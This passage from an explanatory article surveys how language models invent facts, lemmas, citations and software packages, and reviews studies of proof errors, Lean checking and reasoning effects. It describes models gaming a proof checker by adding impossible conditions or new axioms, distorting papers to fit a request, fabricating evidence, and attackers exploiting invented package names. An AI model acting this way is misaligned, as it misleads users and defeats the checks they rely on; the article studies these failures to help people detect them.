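These features also affect behaviour. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma model made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one case the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The "unknown" feature appears to work by weakening the part of the model that retrieves facts about a name.

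This suggests how a model could attribute a famous person's characteristics to a lesser-known person. If the lesser-known person's name activates the "known" feature by mistake, the model may retrieve facts when it should decline to answer. But Ferrando and colleagues did not measure how often real names that resemble famous ones activate the feature by mistake, or whether the retrieved facts belong to the famous person.

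A model can confuse an entity in the prompt with one it learned about in training or with another entity in the prompt. The two errors would look the same in a derivation, but they have different remedies. Replacing every real name with an unfamiliar one should remove errors that come from stored knowledge. It should have little effect on binding errors, in which the model attaches information to the wrong entity in the prompt.

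## What happens when the derivation is a mathematical proof?

Most of the premises in a mathematical proof don't appear in the problem. Besides the problem's conditions, a mathematician may use axioms, definitions and any published theorem. A reader therefore can't find an invented rule by checking the proof against a list, the way Heyman and Zylberberg checked the edges of a graph.

Entailment is also too weak a test for proofs. The axioms of mathematics entail every theorem, including the one the model is supposed to prove, so "the theorem is true" would pass as a supported step. A better test is whether the reader can check each step or look up an established result behind it. If a model presents a claim as established when nobody has established it, the claim counts as invented, even if it later turns out to be true.

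### Invented results in ordinary mathematical prose

Suppose a proof needs a certain bounded sequence to converge, meaning that its terms settle towards a single number. Being bounded is not enough, since 0, 1, 0, 1, ... stays between 0 and 1 for ever without settling. A model could still assert that the sequence converges in any of these ways:

- It cites "Lemma 4.2" of a real textbook that contains no such lemma.
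- It cites the monotone convergence theorem but ignores a condition. The theorem covers bounded sequences whose terms only rise or only fall, and the model applies it to one that may do both.
- It writes that convergence is "standard" or "well known" and gives no source.

A proof that applies the monotone convergence theorem without checking that the sequence is monotone is in effect using an invented rule, "every bounded sequence converges". If a proof cites a Lemma 4.2 that doesn't exist, a reader can look for it and find that it is missing, but a reader can't do this when the proof calls a claim "standard" and cites no source.

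Strong models have made errors like these on research problems. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines the results of First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' unpublished work. The mathematicians tested leading models of the time on them, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. On a topology question, several responses attributed nonexistent lemmas to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and at least one seems to have invented a whole paper. On a representation theory question, a response relied on a "standard" existence result that, according to the question's author, has never held.

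One probability question was whether a certain probability measure and a shifted copy of it are equivalent, meaning that they give probability zero to the same events. The correct answer is no. The model claimed that the measure was equivalent to a simpler one and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", but the claim is false in three dimensions. The model then validly deduced the wrong answer from this one false claim. The error has the same structure as the invented fact about Erin's kindness.

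### An audit of eight proofs

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, attempt these three questions. The audit covered eight proofs, three each for the probability and topology questions and two for the representation theory question. None of the eight proofs solved its problem.

A program extracted 22 citations from the proofs and searched for each one in an online archive of papers. It matched 16, and the search was inconclusive for the other six. The auditor did not confirm that any of the 22 were false, though one bibliography entry could not be found anywhere.

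This is weak evidence that the citations were sound. The program accepted a match if a single surname agreed, and it once matched a citation to an unrelated paper on gravitational waves. It also checked only whether a paper existed, not whether the paper contained the claim, so a nonexistent lemma attributed to a real paper, like those in the First Proof responses, would have passed.

The auditor also read the proofs by hand and found at least one essential but unjustified claim in every one. One proof repeated the false claim about equivalent measures almost word for word. Another applied a real theorem about certain integrals to an integral with an extra factor that the theorem does not cover, although that factor was the point of the question. In four of the eight proofs, no telltale phrase such as "fundamental result" marked the unjustified claim. The model had used a theorem or formula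 where its conditions did not hold, without comment.

Eight proofs on three questions, read by one person, can't establish how common such claims are. The researchers also chose these questions because First Proof's models had made this kind of error on them. Five of the eight proofs reached a wrong final answer, so each of those had to contain a mistake somewhere. The audit is more informative about the form of the mistakes, which were unjustified claims rather than slips in calculation. Checking citations would not have revealed them.

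### How larger studies classify the errors

Three larger studies sorted the errors in models' proofs into types, but they drew the lines in different places.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, gave ten reasoning models 200 proof problems, from middle-school to undergraduate level. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the proofs and assigned the errors to ten types. One type, "hidden assumption", is the use of a theorem or operation without establishing that its conditions hold. For example, a model may differentiate a function that is given only as continuous. Guo and colleagues regard this as a form of hallucination, but the condition could be true even though the model didn't check it.

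In *IMProofBench*, by Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), research mathematicians wrote 77 problems in their own fields and graded the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The current version includes models from 2026, most of which could search the web and run mathematical software. Graders marked each answer for incorrect logic, hallucination, calculation errors and conceptual errors. The hallucination category covers only references to theorems, papers or results that don't exist. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues discuss unfounded assumptions under incorrect logic.

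In *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026) used 34 problems from 11 robotics papers. In each, the model had to prove how close a route-planning algorithm comes to the best possible route, for instance that its route is never more than 1.5 times as long. The researchers separated logical errors from hallucinations. Logical errors include "unsupported inference", where a step claims that B follows from A although A is not enough. Hallucinations include inserting assumptions, but also working on an irrelevant problem and ignoring the given conditions.

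The definitions don't settle every case, but the three errors about the bounded sequence would probably fall under these labels:

| Study | Nonexistent lemma | Real theorem without its condition | Claim called "standard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Bhattacharjee | citation fabrication | premise smuggling | premise smuggling |
| Guo and colleagues | no type of its own | hidden assumption | vague argument |
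| Schmitt and colleagues | hallucination | incorrect logic | incorrect logic or hallucination |
| Yang and colleagues | inserted assumption | unsupported inference | result without citation |

A low rate of "hallucination" in one of these studies can therefore coexist with many invented premises, because most of them carry another label.

### What the larger studies found

Guo and colleagues found that the four most common types of error were hidden assumptions, violations of logic, vague arguments and incomplete proofs. The pattern was similar across all ten models, although their accuracy ranged from 14% for o1 and the first DeepSeek-R1 to 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. As problems became harder, the share of hidden assumptions fell slightly while the other three types became more common.

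These results depend heavily on the grader. When another model graded the same proofs, o3's accuracy rose from 32.5% to 63.5%. Human graders mostly agreed with Gemini about which proofs were correct, but they did not check how it classified the errors.

The models in *IMProofBench* were stronger, and GPT-5.4 fully solved an estimated 49% of the problems. Incorrect logic was the most common error and affected 42% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6. Every other type of error, including hallucination, affected less than 20% of each model's answers. According to Schmitt and colleagues, a flawed answer often contained just one false claim or simplifying assumption that made the problem much easier. The models stated it confidently, for example as a consequence of a "well-known result". Sometimes several models independently took the same shortcut, so comparing their answers could falsely reassure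 a user.

These labels are also uncertain. When more than one mathematician graded the same answers, they agreed on incorrect logic 67% of the time and on hallucination 74% of the time. Some of the second graders marked an answer wrong because they didn't know that a result it cited was real. These mistakes show how hard it is to tell real theorems from invented ones outside one's own speciality.

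In the robotics study, four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Qwen3.5) made 136 attempts without extra help, and 21 succeeded. Unsupported inference was the most frequent error, with 160 instances. The proofs also omitted or contradicted given conditions 106 times and inserted assumptions 61 times. Some, for example, relied on the assumption that a direct route is never longer than a detour, which the problem did not guarantee. GPT-5.2 judged the proofs first, including its own, and people then checked the evaluation.

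Yang and colleagues also gave the models the key lemmas from each original paper. Inserted assumptions fell from 61 to 45 and unsupported inferences from 160 to 136. Qwen3.5's success rate rose from 9% to 44%. These changes fit the gap-filling explanation, but most of the errors remained. The models also often applied the supplied lemmas without checking their conditions.

The studies' figures can't be ranked against one another because *IMProofBench* gives the share of answers with each error, Guo and colleagues give each type's share among incorrect proofs, and Yang and colleagues count every instance. But unjustified steps outnumber outright fabrications in the studies that separate the two.

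### An invented lemma in Lean

In a formal proof, a model cannot justify a claim just by calling it "standard". It writes the proof in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from accepted definitions, axioms and proved results. Most users rely on Mathlib, a large library of results already proved in Lean.

Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, give `Int.toNat_add_of_nonneg` as an example of a lemma name that models made up. A short proof could use it like this:

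```lean
theorem toNat_sum (a b : ℤ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
    (a + b).toNat = a.toNat + b.toNat := by
  exact Int.toNat_add_of_nonneg ha hb
```

The function `toNat` leaves zero and positive whole numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The first two lines state the theorem that if *a* and *b* are both at least 0, applying `toNat` to their sum gives the same result as applying it to each and then adding. The last line is the entire proof, which presents the theorem as exactly what the named lemma provides under conditions `ha` and `hb`.

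The invented lemma name looks right because it follows Mathlib's naming conventions, but Lean reports an unknown identifier and rejects the proof. The theorem is true, and the proof works with the real lemma, `Int.toNat_add`.

Lean also rejects a proof that applies a real lemma without its conditions. If the model left out `hb`, Lean would not accept the lemma as a proof of the theorem. The condition matters because with *a* = 1 and *b* = –1, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

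A model that can't prove a step may write `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean process the rest of the file but marks the proof as unfinished. Some models use `sorry` often, which is more honest than inventing a lemma. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no usable proof in 27% of its failures, and Klingner and colleagues attribute most of these to `sorry` and a similar command.

### How often models use names that do not exist

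Klingner and colleagues tested 14 models on 50 competition problems and on 50 problems closer to real work in Mathlib, each with its own definitions and lemmas. Names that did not exist caused 4,366 failures, or 7.7% of the total. The share ranged from 2.5% for a version of Goedel-Prover, a model specialised in Lean, to 15.1% for GPT-OSS-120B. It was 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.7% for GPT-5.4.

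*VeriSoftBench*, a 2026 set of problems about proving software correct, found a much higher share for Gemini 3 Pro:

| Problems | Models | Share of failures due to unknown names |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Klingner and colleagues) | 14 models | 5.6% |
| Mathlib-style problems (Klingner and colleagues) | 14 models | 9.3% |
| Software, selected context (*VeriSoftBench*) | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.3% |
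| Software, full project as context (*VeriSoftBench*) | Gemini 3 Pro | 48.9% |

One likely reason for the gap is that each software project defines its own names, which a model had little chance to learn in training. Giving the model the full project did not help, just as listing every edge of a graph did not stop models from inventing edges. The two studies also counted errors differently, since *VeriSoftBench* used only the first error message for each failed theorem.

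When Lean reports an unknown name, the model may have named a real theorem but omitted the prefix that tells Lean where to find it, as Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MA-ProofBench*. Counts of unknown names also miss some inventions. In some attempts at the problems in *FATE*, a 2025 algebra set, a model uses a real lemma but gets its conclusion wrong. Lean finds the name, so it reports a different error.

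The mathematics behind a proof with an invented name can also be sound. In *Construction-Verification*, a 2026 study of applied mathematics in Lean, a model had to show that the smallest convex set containing a given set is the intersection of all convex sets containing it. It cited `convexHull_eq_sInter`, which does not exist, but Mathlib has the result as `convexHull_eq_iInter`. The model had therefore remembered a real theorem and got one letter of its name wrong, although *Construction-Verification* presents the error as a sign that the model relied on memorised patterns rather than reasoning in Lean.

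Pu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They tested models on proving 200 theorems of mathematical analysis in Lean, and the models failed mainly because they invented names or left proofs unfinished. With eight tries at each of the 100 undergraduate problems, the best model, GPT-5.5, had a 16% success rate and GLM-5.1 scored below 1%. Yet when GLM-5.1 wrote ordinary proofs of the same theorems, GPT-5.5 graded 90 as fully correct. Even if that grading was generous, GLM-5.1's main difficulty was probably with Lean and its library rather than with the mathematics.

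#### Undefined names without a library

The ProofGrid tests in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) use no library. They use a proof language small enough to explain in a short prompt and problems made of abstract statements such as "if B, then A". Any undefined name in a proof is therefore the model's invention, not a library name it got wrong. In one example, a proof referred to "premise-1" although the problem had no premises.

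Another type of error is closer to an invented fact. A model applies a rule to a statement that is not a premise, a current supposition, or something it has already derived.

On the simplest proof-writing task, the researchers used a checker that accepted proofs with small notation errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid proofs for 99% of the problems, so undefined names and all other errors invalidated only about 1%. GPT-4o, an older model, failed on 85%, though some of those failures came from notation errors. As models improved, their remaining errors tended to be in logic rather than form.

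Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often rejected a faulty step shown in isolation, even though they had used the same step in a proof. Not knowing that the inference is invalid can't fully explain such errors.

### What a proof checker cannot catch

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the theorem as stated. It can't tell whether that statement is the one the user had in mind.

Suppose a model adds the condition *b* < 0 to the theorem above. No number is both at least 0 and below 0, so the theorem now applies to nothing. Lean would accept a proof of it even if the conclusion were 0 = 1. The added condition is an invented premise, but Lean treats every condition in the statement as given.

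A model could also declare the claim it needs as a new axiom. Lean permits this, but it can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a user who asks for the list will see the new one.

Researchers guard against these tricks outside the checker. Klingner and colleagues rejected any proof that contained `sorry`. They also attached only the body of each proof to the original theorem, so a model's changes to the statement had no effect. This works when a trusted formal statement already exists. If the model must also translate the theorem from ordinary language, someone has to compare the translation with the original.

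That comparison can be subtle because a faithful translation sometimes needs an extra condition. One exam question in *MA-ProofBench* is to prove that, in a certain kind of space, a closed convex set always contains a point nearest to any given point. Taken literally, this is false, since an empty set contains no points. A human reader assumes that the set is not empty, but the Lean version has to include that condition. Pu and colleagues had three experts translate each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and accepted the statement only if at least two approved.

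### Correct proofs from models that invent lemmas

When Lean rejects a name, the model can search the library and try again. The instructions in *AIProver*, an October 2026 system for turning research mathematics into Lean, list invented lemma names first among three mistakes that cause most failures, and tell the model to search Mathlib rather than guess. They also require the formal theorem to have the same conditions and conclusion as the original.

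Feedback from Lean doesn't always help. Klingner and colleagues compared 32 rounds of correction based on Lean's error messages with 32 independent attempts. Correction raised the success rate by an average of 7.7 percentage points on competition problems but lowered it by an average of 1.4 points on the Mathlib-style problems, though Claude Opus 4.7 gained 22 points on the latter. The researchers ran the correction procedure only once, and suspect that weaker models lost track of the long error messages.

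Models that invent lemmas can still produce correct proofs if given enough attempts. Klingner and colleagues attributed 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures to nonexistent names, but the model proved 92% of the competition problems when given up to 32 rounds of correction. Claude Opus 4.7 proved 86% of the Mathlib-style problems in the same way. The researchers also mention an earlier example, Google's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in Lean.

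A finished Lean proof contains no invented lemmas, but it doesn't show how often the model invented one along the way, because it leaves out the lemmas that the model tried and Lean rejected.

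## How does this differ from hallucination in other settings?

Lean can reject an invented lemma because it has a library to search. There may be no comparable library when a language model answers a history question or summarises a report. Researchers who study those tasks define hallucination in their own ways, and at least one of their definitions would exclude "Erin is kind".

### Two ways to classify hallucinations

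One classification, from research on summaries and similar tasks, compares the output with its source text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article about a company that missed analysts' revenue expectations. A summary claiming that the company exceeded them contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary added that the chief executive planned to resign, that would be an extrinsic hallucination.

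*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a broader classification because language models often answer without a source text. A factuality hallucination, such as the claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, conflicts with real-world facts or can't be verified against them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or the supplied text, or is inconsistent with the rest of the output. For example, a summary is unfaithful if it says the Nile rises in a mountain range when the passage says it rises in the Great Lakes region. An error between reasoning steps, such as "2x = 8, so x = 3", is also a faithfulness hallucination.

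By these definitions, an invented fact is unfaithful and usually extrinsic. "Erin is kind" adds to the premises without contradicting them, and so does the invented rule "quiet people are kind". Either would be intrinsic if the premises contradicted it.

Entity confusion can be either intrinsic or extrinsic. Attributing Eric's kindness to Erin is extrinsic in the original problem, but it would be intrinsic if one of the premises were that Erin is unkind. The classification depends on the premises about Erin, not on the source of the error, so it can't separate confusion from pure invention.

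Finer classifications don't solve this. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 types of hallucination. One of them, "baseless information", fits invented facts and rules well, because it covers unsupported statements only in tasks that require strict adherence to the given text. But *HAD* puts confusion between individuals under factuality, as Huang and colleagues do with wrong entities. Neither list has a type for attributing to one person what the prompt said about another.

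### True hallucinations and false premises

Whether a statement counts as invented depends on the problem's premises, not on whether it is true in the real world. Suppose the premises are that every whale is a fish, every fish has gills, and Moby is a whale. These entail "Moby has gills", so a derivation should include it even though no real whale has gills. "Whales are mammals" is an invented rule if a derivation uses it as a premise, even though it is true.

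The same conflict arises outside logic problems. Liu and colleagues describe a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is then asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Researchers who study summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but those who study factual questions might not, because the reply is true.

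To settle such cases, Liu and colleagues propose that every test should specify three things:

- the reference world, meaning whatever determines what is true for the task, such as a document, a database or the real world
- the view, meaning the part of that world the model can see
- the conflict policy, meaning which source prevails when sources disagree.

Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false.

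This definition works for Sherlock Holmes but gives an odd result for deduction. "Erin is kind" counts as a hallucination in the closed-world version of a problem, where it is false, but not in the open-world version, where it is unknown. One way to repair the definition is to also count false implications. Presenting "Erin is kind" as given implies that the premises supply it, which is false in both versions.

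*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and includes outputs that contain no false statement. Its "procedural hallucination" is a set of true statements that the model reached by flawed reasoning or without proper evidence. This resembles a derivation that reaches the right answer through an unsupported step. Under the paper's formal definition, however, a true statement counts as a hallucination if no single item in the training data supports it. Outsiders can rarely check this, and the definition would include a correct conclusion drawn from two separate documents.

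### Five settings compared

The reference world determines most of the practical differences between settings:

| Setting | Reference for checking | Can a program check it? | How errors spread | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical derivation | the premises and what they entail | yes, after accurate translation into logic | later steps can inherit the error | checking each step against the premises |
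| Recalling facts without sources | the real world | easily only for questions with known answers | later claims may build on a wrong fact | retrieval, reasoning, declining to answer |
| Summarising a document | the document | partly, by a model that compares the texts | an error often stays in one sentence, but readers may repeat it | tying statements to passages in the source |
| Answering from retrieved documents | the documents, which normally override memory | partly, but the documents may themselves be wrong | one bad document can affect every answer that uses it | better retrieval and a clear rule for conflicts |
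| Writing code that uses packages | the public list of packages | yes for existence, no for safety | installing the wrong package can run harmful code | looking up the name, then checking the package itself |

A remedy for hallucination in one setting may not work in another. Retrieval, for example, involves searching for documents and adding them to the prompt. According to Liu and colleagues, it works by giving the model more information to draw on. It therefore helps most when the answer is a standalone fact that somebody has written down, such as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and much less when the model has to infer the answer. In a self-contained logic problem, the model can already see every premise, so there is nothing to retrieve. Mathematical proof is a mixed case, since a model can look up a lemma but still has to apply it correctly.

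Even when given the right document, a model can misread it or fall back on memory. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the retrieved page explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model answers "Freedstadt" anyway, which is like a derivation that contradicts a given premise.

Automatic checks also depend on having a reference to check against. Xu, Hu and colleagues trained a detector on about 90,000 examples, most of them containing an error that GPT-4o had inserted. On a test set in which half the examples contained an error, it correctly identified whether an example had one 89% of the time. But on a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored only 36 at identifying wrongly recalled facts and 27 at identifying facts that the model had misinterpreted or mixed up. It often labelled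 these as "no hallucination", mainly because it had only the supplied text and lacked the background knowledge to recognise them. Errors inserted on purpose may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so the 89% could overstate how well the detector works on natural errors.

### Nonexistent software packages

Programmers usually install packages of existing code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code may tell the user to install a package that doesn't exist.

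In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often five models invent software packages: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered nearly 40,000 programming questions in April 2026, and between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist at the time. An earlier study of 16 models, using the same questions, found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The newer models are therefore about as accurate as good commercial models were in 2024, and DeepSeek, the only open model of the five, does not lag behind the others as open models did in the earlier study.

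The ranking depends on how the rate is measured. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest rate per response, largely because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Models could similarly lower their rate of invented edges in the path-finding puzzles by giving up on some of them.

Checking a package name is harder than checking an edge in a graph. Churilov's first results were too high by about a fifth, mainly because some real packages have one name for installing and another for use in code. For example, Python programmers install "PyYAML" but write "import yaml". A checker that looks only for "yaml" can mistake correct code for an invention, much as a theorem prover may reject "a father is a parent". Churilov corrected for this and checked the remaining names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry and two rounds at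 least 12 hours apart.

The registry also differs from a list of premises because anyone can change it. An attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and put malicious code under it, a technique known as slopsquatting. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so one registration could reach users of several companies' models. More than half of those names differed from a real package's name by a single character.

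So far, few people seem to have registered such names. Of the 2,282 names that did not exist when a model invented them, 25 appeared in the registries within about six months. At least one of these carried malware, though some of the others may have been harmless or registered by researchers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

An invented package name may do more harm if a package with that name exists, because installing a missing package fails and the user notices. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small models running on users' own computers already existed on PyPI as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. Its remedy adds a second check for suspicious packages, then has the model try again or passes the request to another model. This produced code without invented packages for 76% of 300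 test prompts, some of which were designed to induce the error.

A package lookup is therefore a weaker test than Lean's, because a registry confirms only that somebody has used the name.

### Does more reasoning reduce hallucination?

Reasoning models made fewer unsupported steps than general models when the premises determined the answer. Results from other settings are mixed, so this does not show that more reasoning reduces hallucination everywhere.

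#### Requests with a strict condition

In January 2026, *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The request was deliberately hard to satisfy, because researchers in these areas publish most of their best-known work at conferences. The models had no search tools. They also had to fill in every field of the response and could not add an explanation, so they could not answer "I don't know".

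Twenty students looked up the recommended papers, and Niimi sorted the errors into three types. A model could name a real paper that was not a journal article, alter a real paper's details to make it look like one, or make up a paper entirely. The last row below is what remains after subtracting all three:

| Result | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
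|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, wrong type of publication | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, distorted to fit | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Nonexistent paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these errors | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

(The 8.0% comes from Niimi's count of 20 records out of 250. The paper also gives the figure as 8.8%.)

With reasoning, GPT-5.2 and Gemini broke the condition much less often, but they distorted about twice as many papers. One of the models listed Autoformer, a NeurIPS conference paper, as an article in an IEEE journal and gave it an issue number and page numbers. Fabrication also increased, though for GPT-5.2 the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

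Niimi concludes that reasoning replaces honest violations with distortions that are harder to detect. The errors did change in this way, but the last row also shows a large benefit. If the three error types don't overlap, as their definitions imply, GPT-5.2 met the request without any of these errors about five times as often when it reasoned, and Gemini more than twice as often. Some of those records may still have contained smaller mistakes, such as wrong page numbers. With reasoning, the number of fully accurate records, whether or not they met the condition, rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini.

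The distortions look like gap filling. A conference paper fails the condition "is a journal article", and changing where it was published makes it seem to meet that condition. This is a guess, because Niimi did not examine the models' reasoning. It is also unclear how often the models would have distorted anything if they had been allowed to return fewer than ten papers.

#### Questions with false assumptions

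A user may build a false claim into a request, for example by asking for an article on why a useless remedy works. A good answer rejects that claim, whereas a model doing a logical derivation has to accept the premises in the prompt, even if they are false.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi tested this in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (May 2026). They turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with supporting evidence. They tested six models from 2025, each with reasoning and with little or none. A language model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, and its judgements closely matched those of human annotators.

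Reasoning raised overall accuracy by between 2 and about 11 percentage points. But the models still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims, and 37–70% when the user demanded an article. They also judged claims to be either true or false more often, which lowered their accuracy on claims that were partly true. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on those claims fell from 18.5% to 5.0% with reasoning.

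The researchers then read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In most of those cases it also made small factual errors as it gathered evidence, then built on them to reach a confident, coherent and wrong conclusion. In about 12% of the failures, the model fabricated evidence outright, nearly always when the user had asked for a piece of writing. These errors spread in the same way as an invented fact in a derivation, except that the prompt contains no list of premises to check the first error against.

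#### Recalling single facts

Reasoning helps models remember. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the text that originally preceded it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but not who played their first gig there.

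GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested, but without reasoning they could not reliably recall 25–33% of them. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but could not be reliably recalled without it. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers two explanations. Writing more text gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the text contains, and recalling related facts can help it recall the right one. Favouring chains of thought without false statements also improved accuracy, which suggests that a false statement in the reasoning can lead to a wrong answer.

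But better recall doesn't stop a model from guessing when it has nothing to recall. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual knowledge test from the model evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures recall and guessing separately. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including refusals. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 12. Its hallucination rate is 18/30, or 60%, although only 18% of its responses are wrong.

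Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% at maximum reasoning effort, even though only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. A model can also have a low rate without much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has a rate of 8%, presumably because it usually declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

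Claude Fable 5.2 improved only slightly with more effort. Over its three highest settings, its accuracy rose from 77% to 78% to 79%, and its net score from 64 to 65 to 67. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as the description implies, the share of wrong answers stayed at about 12–13% across all three settings.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models at the limits of their knowledge. Reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, but a larger reasoning budget did not increase hallucination. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort. Something other than the length of the reasoning must therefore explain why reasoning models hallucinated more, and one candidate is training that rewards guessing.

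#### Why deduction gives a different result

A model reasoning from stated premises can check each new line against them, because they are still in its context. In the colouring puzzles, reasoning models often corrected edges they had invented. A model that recalls a wrong date has no such text to check it against. Sathyanathan and colleagues similarly argue that models can backtrack in logic and mathematics but get weaker signals that a factual assumption is wrong.

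If this explanation is right, reasoning should mainly reduce errors in reading the information supplied. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, provide a partial test. They placed models in small simulated worlds, including maps made of squares with objects, doors, fires and floods. A program knows the full state of each world, so it can mark every answer. Some questions asked what was currently visible. Others asked about cause and effect, such as what would happen after an action. On the maps, two models gave these rates of wrong answers with and without reasoning:

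| Model | What is visible | Cause and effect | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 3.7% | 20.1% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 1.7% | 25.2% | 6.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 2.8% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 1.1% | 24.0% | 7.7% |

Reasoning more than halved the reading errors, as the explanation predicts, but errors about cause and effect increased. *HalluWorld* counts every false answer as a hallucination, so many of these errors would be invalid inferences rather than inventions if they occurred in a derivation. Some of the harder levels also contained notices that contradicted what the model had seen, and the models' answers tended to agree with the notices. So the increase doesn't necessarily mean reasoning made the models worse at applying rules.

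It also matters whether the information needed for an answer is available. When a premise was missing, most reasoning models abstained less than general ones, which is similar to their behaviour on factual questions they can't answer. Deduction and recall may therefore differ less than they first appear to. In both, reasoning helps a model find and combine information from the prompt or from memory, but when that information is missing, reasoning can lead the model to make up something that fits.

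## What harm does it do where accuracy matters?

Even a model that rarely makes a bad step will get at least one step wrong in many long derivations. If each step is sound with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps of a derivation are sound with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step derivation has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of containing no bad step.

| Chance that each step is sound | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
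|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

Raising accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% cuts the share of flawed 50-step derivations from about 40% to about 5%.

In practice, the steps are not independent, because models sometimes correct a bad step, as they did with many invented edges in the colouring puzzles. If 1% of a model's steps are bad but it corrects four out of five of those before relying on them, only 0.2% of its steps stay bad. The chance of a sound 50-step derivation then rises from 60% to 90%.

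Errors can also share a cause. Suppose a model makes no bad steps on nine problems in ten, but something in the tenth misleads it and makes 10% of its steps bad. On average, 1% of steps are still bad, but now about 90% of 50-step derivations are sound, and the others contain an average of five bad steps each. Running the same problem again is then a poor check, because whatever misled the model the first time will probably mislead it again. A different model may not help either, because several models can take the same shortcut, as they did in *IMProofBench*.

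The formula gives the probability that every step in a derivation is correct. A model can still reach the right answer after a bad step, so how much that step matters depends on whether people rely only on the answer or also on the reasons, as they do in law.

### Invented facts and confused parties in legal analysis

Much legal reasoning resembles the problems about Erin and Eric. A lawyer takes a rule, checks whether the facts of the case meet each of its conditions, and works out the legal consequence. The facts come from the case file, but the lawyer usually has to find the rule elsewhere.

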